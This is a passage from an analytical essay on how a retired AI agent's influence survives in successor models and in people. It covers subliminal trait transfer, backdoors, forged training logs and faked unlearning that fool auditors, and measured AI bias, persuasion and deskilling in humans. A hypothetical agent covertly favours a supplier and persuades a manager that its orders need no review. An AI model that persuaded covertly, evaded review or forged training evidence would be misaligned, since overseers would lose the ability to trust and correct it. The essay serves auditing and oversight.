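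A more elaborate search can sometimes find the hidden trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) searches for an instruction that would have made the original model likely to produce the data. The method first optimises a string of artificial tokens, then asks the model to put that string into words and keeps the sentences that best predict the data. On number lists from teacher models told to love an animal, it identified the animal in 18 of 20 runs, while seven standard search methods never did. It also recovered traits from data that had failed to change a student model.

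So the lists contain evidence, but in these runs only the model that had produced them extracted it. The supporting theory also assumes that the trait came from a written instruction, whereas agent B might have acquired its preference during training.

Subliminal learning does not reliably pass on traits. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found that number lists from an instructed teacher had a meaningful effect on only one of four models, and that transfer failed for complex ideas such as "AI is superior to humans". But complex traits can still transfer. Madl passed on a tendency to agree with users' false statements at about 63% of its strength in the teacher, even after removing from the training signal words that indicate agreement or correction. Four kinds of audit failed to detect the tendency in two families of models.

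### Unlearning and forged training logs

If the company knows that agent B's invoices were in agent C's training data, it can try to remove their effect through machine unlearning, which developed largely in response to privacy laws that let people withdraw their data. Exact unlearning retrains the model without the data. Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights to try to bring them close to what retraining would have produced, for instance by subtracting the recorded updates that involved the data.

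Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that nobody can prove either kind of unlearning from the final weights, because the same weights can arise with or without a given data point. Training usually proceeds in small batches. Each example in a batch has a gradient g, which indicates how to change the weights to fit that example better, and the update uses the average:

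new w = w − η · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_b) / b,

where η sets the size of the step and b is the number of examples. Suppose a model has one weight, w = 10, and η = 0.1. A batch with gradients 4 and 2 averages 3, so w becomes 9.7. A different batch with gradients 1 and 5 also averages 3 and gives the same result.

If the example with gradient 4 was agent B's invoice, the company can rewrite its training log to list the second batch instead. If it does the same at every step that used one of agent B's invoices, the new log will list none of them but still lead to exactly the same final weights. An auditor who recalculates each step will find no error.

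Real models have many weights, so a substitute batch rarely matches exactly. Thudi and colleagues tried the attack on a small network that recognises digits. They sampled batches at random and kept the closest match, which gave errors of about 10⁻⁶ with batches of 1,000 examples. Large batches make forging easier because their averages differ less from one another.

"On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning" concludes that a company's only auditable claim about unlearning is that it ran a particular procedure. The auditor therefore needs evidence of the computation itself, such as a cryptographic proof that it used certain data. Even that may not be enough, because a company could train on forged batches and obtain a truthful proof. These batches leave out the data to be unlearned but produce nearly the same model updates, so the audit also has to control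 where the data came from.

A forged history can also preserve the influence it conceals. The company chooses the substitute batches because they reproduce the effect of agent B's invoices. Even if it then trained the model only on those batches, the invoices would still shape the model through that choice, much as Long and Paulo's selection shaped their model.

### How far auditors can detect false claims

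Later work suggests that existing forgeries are easier to catch than Thudi and colleagues' results implied. Recalculating a training step gives slightly different results each time, because graphics processors may add numbers in a different order. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured these harmless differences in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*. When a forger had to replace a whole batch, the forging errors at standard precision were at least 10,000 times larger than the harmless differences. When only one example needed replacing, the gap varied widely, and at one lower precision it sometimes disappeared.

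An auditor has to decide how much error to allow. For the digit network, honest recalculations on the same graphics card differed by only about 10⁻⁸, so an error of 10⁻⁶ would be detectable. But honest recalculations on a different card could differ by up to 10⁻⁶. The auditor might then reject an honest company if the limit is strict, or accept a forgery if it is loose.

Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, prove that suitable substitutes are rare. If a data point has d features and the auditor allows an error of ε, the volume of points that could replace it shrinks at least as fast as

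ε^((d − r)/2),

where r depends on the model. For linear regression r is 2, so with ten features, an error limit ten times stricter reduces this bound by a factor of 10,000. Forgers don't pick points at random, but rarity still constrains them. Ordinary examples tend to leave detectable errors, while specially constructed ones may look out of place in the dataset.

Other researchers test the model instead of its log. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) first show that a provider can easily fake the usual evidence, which is the model's answers about the supposedly removed data. In one attack, a filter recognises that data and returns answers borrowed from examples the model never saw. This attack deceived output-based verifiers 97.7% of the time without changing the model. Another attack, which retrained only the final layer to fake the removal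 of a whole class of images, succeeded 97.0% of the time.

Their own verifier compares the internal activations of the original and supposedly cleaned models, both on the removed data and on similar data the provider kept. After real unlearning, the activations should change more for the removed data. The verifier measures this difference in four ways and requires at least two to show it. It was right 98.9% of the time when whole classes were removed and 94.9% when individual examples were, and it rejected more than 99% of the faked submissions.

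These tests covered image classifiers and assumed that the auditor's software reported the activations accurately. The verifier would catch a company that submitted its old weights with a forged log, since the model would not have changed. But it might also reject an honest company, because a properly retrained model might respond to agent B's invoices much as before if the remaining data contained near-duplicates of them.

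Two further designs follow Thudi and colleagues' advice and check the procedure. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a calculation was correct without disclosing the data, and adds defences against two known ways of choosing substitute batches. In *TrustErase* (2026), a central authority does the initial training and later checks the provider's model against the authority's own reference. This gives the authority strong evidence, but the provider has to let an outsider train its model.

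### Retraining, records and deletion orders

Retraining from clean data avoids having to measure what agent B's data did, but it takes as much computation as the original training unless the company planned ahead. Thudi and colleagues describe a method called SISA, which splits the data into separate parts and trains one model on each. Removing a single record then means retraining only one model, which is 5% of the work if there are 20 parts. But an agent's output is usually more scattered. If 50 of agent B's records are spread at random over the 20 parts, the company should expect to retrain about 92% of the models.

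A retrained model is free of the data the company removed, but the company may have missed other data that agent B influenced. Clean data would have to exclude agent B's replies, examples it graded or selected, and output from any other model that learned from agent B.

The company can identify that material only if it kept records. To make tampering with them detectable, it can compute a digital fingerprint of each training batch and give the fingerprints to an outside party before training starts. If someone later swapped a batch in the log, its fingerprint would no longer match. The fingerprints alone show only which data the company declared. To check that it trained on that data, the company must store the batches and intermediate weights, and someone must recalculate at least a sample of the training steps. The records must also be tied to the weights the company deploys, because it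 could carry out a second, undeclared training run.

Good records make it possible to trace which models agent B's output reached, even if nobody can tell how it affected them. Madl likewise concludes that provenance records for the training process are the best remaining safeguard against conditional behaviour that no test of the finished model detects.

Regulators have sometimes required companies to delete the model itself. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission finalised an order requiring Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, to delete facial-recognition models it had developed using customers' photos. In 2022, a settlement required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms derived from data it had collected from children without proper parental consent.

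An order to delete a model avoids the dispute over whether unlearning worked, but the company also loses everything the model learned from lawful data. Full compliance removes only the company's own copies of the weights. Removing student models as well would require an order that covers them and records that let the regulator identify them.

### When two models have identical weights

Suppose the company trains agent C twice, once with agent B's output and once without, and the two sets of weights come out identical. Agent B's output then made no difference to the weights, and both versions will behave the same way with the same inputs, tools and settings. The company has no reason to run one rather than the other.

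That conclusion holds only if the second training run excluded agent B's influence. If the company instead compares agent C's weights before and after a supposed unlearning and finds them identical, whatever agent B contributed is still there. Two models can also match because both contain the same backdoor.

Responsibility also depends on the history. If agent C starts overpaying Northgate, the preference might have come from agent B, from a supplier who tampered with the data or from an employee who chose the examples. Any of these could produce the same weights. Thudi and colleagues add that even a valid training log can't establish which data caused a failure unless something rules out forging.

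The training history also reveals other affected models. For example, a sales-forecasting model may have been trained on agent B's output even though its weights look nothing like agent C's. Comparing the two models would reveal no connection, but a record of every training run that used agent B's output would list both.

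## Influence that remains in human overseers

Agent B may have trained the manager, not just agent C. After a year of working with agent B, the manager may believe that Northgate is the most reliable supplier because agent B kept recommending it. The manager may also reject any quote more than 5% above last year's price, a rule copied from agent B. The manager may trust agent C without checking it if agent B was usually accurate, or distrust all AI advice if agent B once made an embarrassing mistake. The manager may also be out of practice at comparing quotes. The supplier file may describe one of Northgate's rivals as "high risk" without noting that this was agent B's guess.

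The company can't revoke any of these the way it would revoke a credential. A supplier's system checks a credential before accepting an order, but a person acts on a belief without any check on where it came from. A manager who reauthorises one of agent B's orders may therefore still be acting under agent B's influence.

### Repeating an AI's errors after its help has ended

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked people to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue. Each picture contained 2,500 cells, some dark and some light, and the diagnosis depended on which colour was more common. Some participants also saw a "positive" or "negative" label, which they believed was an AI's recommendation. The label was right for most pictures but always wrong for pictures with 40% dark and 60% light cells.

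In the second of three experiments, 100 people classified 60 pictures with the AI's labels and 99 did so without them. Everyone then classified 25 more pictures without help. On the kind of picture that the AI had always got wrong, people who had worked with it made errors 18% of the time, compared with 5% for the others. The second set also included pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer. People who had worked with the AI classified 58% of these in the direction of its error, compared with 43% for the others, so they had extended the error to cases the AI had never advised them on.

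Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found the effect again with a stricter comparison. They ran a similar experiment with 243 people, some of whom never received AI help. They warned another group beforehand that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes.

| Group | Errors while the AI was on | Errors afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AI help, no warning | 35% | 24% |
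| AI help, with a warning | 32% | 15% |
| No AI help at any point | 4% | 6% |

These figures cover only the kind of picture that the AI got wrong. Without a warning, the AI added 31 percentage points to the error rate while it was on and 18 points after it was off, so nearly 60% of its effect remained. The benefit of the warning is less certain, because the warned group's 15% error rate did not differ significantly from either other group's. An earlier experiment in the same paper, with 198 people, gives stronger evidence that a warning helps. After the AI was off, the error rate was about 14% with a warning and 28% without one.

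Vicente and Matute's 2023 paper describes the influence as "long term", but people began the second set of pictures straight after the first. The whole task in the 2026 experiment took about 13 minutes. The participants were students and online volunteers rather than clinicians, and they had no reason to remember the task the next day. It's also unclear whether they learned a new rule from the AI or were slow to start looking carefully again. The slowness would probably wear off within the hour, but a learned rule might last longer.

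There is less evidence from real work. Vicente and Matute cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues think the clinicians had intuitively worked out the model's criteria. If so, the clinicians had copied an unwritten decision rule, which an auditor could not find by reading the hospital's procedures.

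### What remains of persuasion after months

Persuasion studies have followed people for longer. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) paid people to discuss British policy questions with either an AI or a human persuader. Some of the human persuaders were champion debaters or professional canvassers. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

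In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 of them rated the same policies. The AI had originally moved these people by 12.9 points, of which 1.9 remained (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

An average of 1.9 points could mean that everyone kept a tiny change of mind, or that one person in 25 kept a change of nearly 50 points and the rest kept none. The difference might matter little in an election, but it would matter in a company with one manager, and the average doesn't show whether that manager kept a tiny change, a large one or none.

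Changes in behaviour faded too. In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the participants another £1 and could no longer detect any effect.

Agent B might also have slipped its preferences into conversations about other things. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested covert persuasion on 3,160 people who had already used the researchers' chatbot for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation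 with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, these shifts correspond to about 1 percentage point for the covert argument and 21 for the open conversation. The true effect of the covert argument could easily be zero, since the confidence interval for the 1-point estimate runs from −1.6 to 3.7.

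One reason for the small covert effect is that four in ten users in that group never saw the chatbot mention basic income. A purchasing agent would not have this problem, because it discusses suppliers every day. But even among users who saw the argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, perhaps because a passing remark is less convincing than a full discussion. So a company investigating agent B should probably start with its reports and direct recommendations rather than its asides.

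We can learn little about how long either effect lasts from the contrast between 1 point and 21. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards and the covert effect at the end of the eight weeks, and did not follow up either. In a separate experiment, they had users discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably, and about 60% of the effect remained after three weeks.

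| Influence | First measurement | Later measurement |
|---|---|---|
| AI's diagnostic error, 2026 experiment (Vicente and Matute) | 18 points more errors, within minutes | None |
| AI conversation about policy (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
| Human conversation about policy (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 7.3 points | Not detectable after 5 to 10 months |
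| AI appeal for donations (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 21 pence in the pound | Not detectable after about 4.5 months |
| Eight weeks of covert argument (Velez and colleagues) | 0.034 standard deviations | None |
| One open conversation (Velez and colleagues) | 0.36 standard deviations | None |
| Favourable account of social media (Velez and colleagues) | 0.168 standard deviations | 0.101 after three weeks |

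None of these experiments closely matches the situation of a manager who has taken an agent's advice every working day for a year. Repetition might make the influence last longer, but Hackenburg and colleagues list this among the questions that still need testing.

### Doctors' detection rates before and after AI

People can lose a skill without changing any belief. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI software can highlight suspicious areas on the screen. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported that after four Polish centres began using AI in some colonoscopies, their doctors found fewer adenomas than before in those done without it.

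*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews the study, which compared 795 unassisted examinations from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 unassisted examinations from the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

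Write a for the effect of the doctors' exposure to AI and t for the effect of everything else that changed between the two periods. The study measured only the sum:

a + t = −6.0.

The total change of −6.0 could be due entirely to AI (a), entirely to other factors (t), or to some combination of the two. More examinations would make the estimate of the total more precise but would not show how much a and t each contributed.

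There are several candidates for t. Science Media Centre Spain (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI arrived, so the doctors may have been busier. The Hospitalist reports that the study found a larger fall in centres that had started with higher detection rates. That could mean that the best doctors had the most skill to lose. It could also be regression to the mean, in which an unusually good three months tends to precede a more ordinary three. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation as a candidate and reports no other study with direct evidence of lost skill.

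Differences between the patients might also have contributed to the lower detection rate. However, the share of women fell from 62% to 55%, which should have raised the rate, because doctors find adenomas more often in men. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for this change and still found an association with AI. They could not adjust for differences that nobody recorded, and the study did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel.

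The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations, so the result doesn't show what happens after a system is retired. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of AI, and counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

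| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after the removal differed significantly from its rate before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill in the Polish study may have been real but temporary. Their own results don't rule out a lasting loss, though. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the odds of finding a polyp extends down to 0.76 times the original odds, which would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish drop. The Norwegian study also had no group of doctors who never used AI, so the less experienced doctors may have lost some skill by using it while improving through practice.

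### Routines and records that outlast the system

A copied rule can outlast the person who copied it if it enters an organisation's procedures or files. Frimpong uses the term "AI debris" for what remains in an institution after it withdraws an AI system, and divides it into six types. Each comes with a question that an evaluator can try to answer from evidence:

| Type of debris | Question |
|---|---|
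| Legitimacy | Do outsiders still distrust the institution, even those whom the system never affected? |
| Accountability | Can the institution name who is responsible today for putting things right? |
| Capability | Could staff do the work competently without the system? |
| Data | Do current records still contain the system's classifications? |
| Procedural | Do working procedures still assume that the system's outputs exist? |
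| Equity | Do particular people still bear unresolved harm from its decisions? |

The questions help to separate problems that need different remedies. If the company's staff can no longer compare quotes, they need practice. If they can compare quotes but the purchasing form still requires an "agent score", someone needs to change the form. If a supplier's file still has the "high risk" label, someone needs to delete it, since training staff won't remove it.

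One of Frimpong's two cases is much better documented than the other. Between 2014 and 2017, Amazon developed a tool that gave job applicants one to five stars. It learned from ten years of hiring decisions that mostly favoured men, and it marked down résumés containing the word "women's". Press reports document this bias and say that recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but did not rely on them alone. Any lasting effect on the recruiters is an inference. Amazon could have tested for one by asking recruiters who had and had not used the tool to assess the same résumés, but no public account describes such a test.

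From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm to select childcare benefit claims for fraud checks, with dual nationality treated as a sign of risk. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, many of whom had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, more than a year after the authority stopped using the algorithm. According to government reports from that year, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation.

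These documented effects of debt, lost trust and slow redress show that harm can continue long after a system stops, but not that the algorithm still influences how officials think. The figures also reflect the authority's conduct as a whole, including what officials decided to do with the families the algorithm selected, so they don't isolate the algorithm's share.

Frimpong proposes a checklist for organisations that withdraw a system. It includes preserving the system's outputs, comparing written procedures from before and after its use, checking for lost skills and tracing its classifications through the records. The company should therefore keep agent B's "high risk" rating and label it as the unverified output of a retired agent. The supplier may need the original rating to challenge a past decision.

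An organisation that follows the checklist collects evidence that others could use against it. Frimpong accepts that few organisations will do this voluntarily, and expects that regulators or large customers will have to require it and that honest disclosure will need some legal protection. Aviation's incident-reporting systems offer similar protection.

### Tests that could identify the influence

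While agent B is still working, the company can hide the agent's advice from the manager in randomly chosen cases. Comparing the manager's decisions with and without the advice shows its immediate effect. This would have shown whether the manager who agreed with agent B nine times out of ten was following its advice.

Randomly withholding an agent's advice can miss the influence of what the manager has already learned from it, because the manager applies that knowledge to the cases without advice. The more completely the manager has absorbed the agent's rule, the less difference withholding the advice makes. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, people who began with the AI's help made errors on 37% of the misleading pictures while it was on and 33% after it was off, which puts the AI's influence at 4 percentage points. But people who had not yet worked with the AI made errors on only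 7%, which puts its influence at 30 points.

To measure lasting influence, the company has to randomise people instead of cases. It could introduce agent B to its buyers in a random order, so that during the rollout some of them have not yet worked with it. Once everyone has worked with agent B, the company has to look elsewhere for reviewers who haven't, such as in another office.

Suppose it finds some and gives both groups the same kind of test cases. The figures below are invented and show how often the buyers chose Northgate:

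| Buyers | Before agent B | After its retirement | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked with agent B | 40% | 55% | +15 points |
| Never saw agent B | 42% | 52% | +10 points |

A before-and-after comparison would blame agent B for all 15 points. But the other buyers also moved towards Northgate, perhaps because it had cut its prices. Subtracting their change leaves

15 − 10 = 5 points.

This estimate assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without agent B. If a Northgate salesperson visited only the first office, the estimate of agent B's influence would include any effect of that visit.

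The estimate is also imprecise. If each of the four percentages comes from 400 independent decisions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to +15 points. With 1,600 independent decisions per percentage, it runs from about 0 to 10. If ten buyers made 160 decisions each, the uncertainty would be greater, because one buyer's decisions tend to resemble each other. To conclude that agent B's influence is negligible, the company would need the whole interval to fall within a margin it considers harmless, and a result that is "not significant" is not enough to show this.

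The company can test a single manager with blind repeat decisions. It takes cases the manager decided before agent B arrived, changes the names, and mixes them with new cases. If the manager's decisions have shifted toward those agent B would have made, agent B may be the reason. People sometimes decide identical cases differently, so the company should also repeat a few cases within the same week to measure how often this manager does. The manager may also have learned from other sources since the original decisions, and a few reviewers who never saw agent B can help check for that.

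Reviewers who never worked with agent B may still read what it wrote. If they see "high risk" in a supplier's file, they can pick up agent B's judgement, and the two groups will look more alike than they should. The company can measure the influence of these written ratings separately, even after agent B is retired, by randomly giving half of the reviewers files without the rating.

Researchers should repeat all of these tests after a gap, because a difference on the first day might reflect a slow return to careful work, while one six months later is more likely to reflect a belief or a rule. The difference can also shrink because of outside causes, so the comparison group has to take the later test as well.

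### Which influence should be undone

Suppose agent B discovered that a supplier charged for delivery twice whenever it split an order, and told the manager. A year after agent B's retirement, the manager still catches the overcharges. Under the definition, this is retained influence, just as a false belief about Northgate is. Someone might object that the definition is too broad, because every good teacher would fail a test of whether their influence had ended.

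The objection is correct that nobody should want a manager to forget something true. But the definition covers only what would have been different, not whether the difference is bad. A company that wants to undo some of agent B's influence therefore needs a separate criterion for choosing which parts to undo.

Truth is the obvious test, and it works well for the delivery charges because anyone can check the invoices. It works less well for a report that is accurate but leaves out everything in favour of Northgate's rivals. It also doesn't settle questions of value, such as whether to pay more for recycled paper. And the company can't rely on the manager to notice which of agent B's claims were false. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to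 whether people felt they had been lied to.

Another criterion is how the agent changed someone's mind. On this view, giving reasons that a person can examine is legitimate, but deceiving them or hiding the purpose of a conversation is not. The covert chatbot would fail even if every sentence it wrote about basic income was accurate. But illegitimate persuasion may look much like ordinary explanation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes earlier large experiments in which the amount of factual content in an AI's replies mattered more for persuasion than tailoring them to the person.

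The company could instead ask whether the manager would keep the belief after learning how agent B produced it. This respects the manager's judgement, but agent B may have influenced that judgement too. Knowing about an error also doesn't always stop people from repeating it. In the third experiment in Vicente and Matute (2023), 81% of participants said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's recommendations.

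A stricter criterion is whether the agent had permission to influence the belief in question. The company asked agent B for advice about paper, not about who should check its orders. If agent B persuaded the manager that its orders needed no review, the company has good reason to reverse that belief even if the advice was sincere. But under a rule against all influence outside an agent's assigned task, the company would also have to discard a correct warning about a fire hazard in the warehouse.

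This may not matter much to people harmed by a decision. The Dutch families needed their money back regardless of what the officials believed or how they came to believe it.

No single criterion works in every case, but independent confirmation settles many. If a colleague who never worked with agent B checks the invoices and finds the double charge, the company has its own reason to keep checking for double charges. If the colleague compares suppliers and finds no reason to prefer Northgate, the manager should see that comparison, and someone else should choose the paper supplier for a while. Asking agent C to talk the manager out of the preference might work faster, but it would replace one agent's influence with another's.
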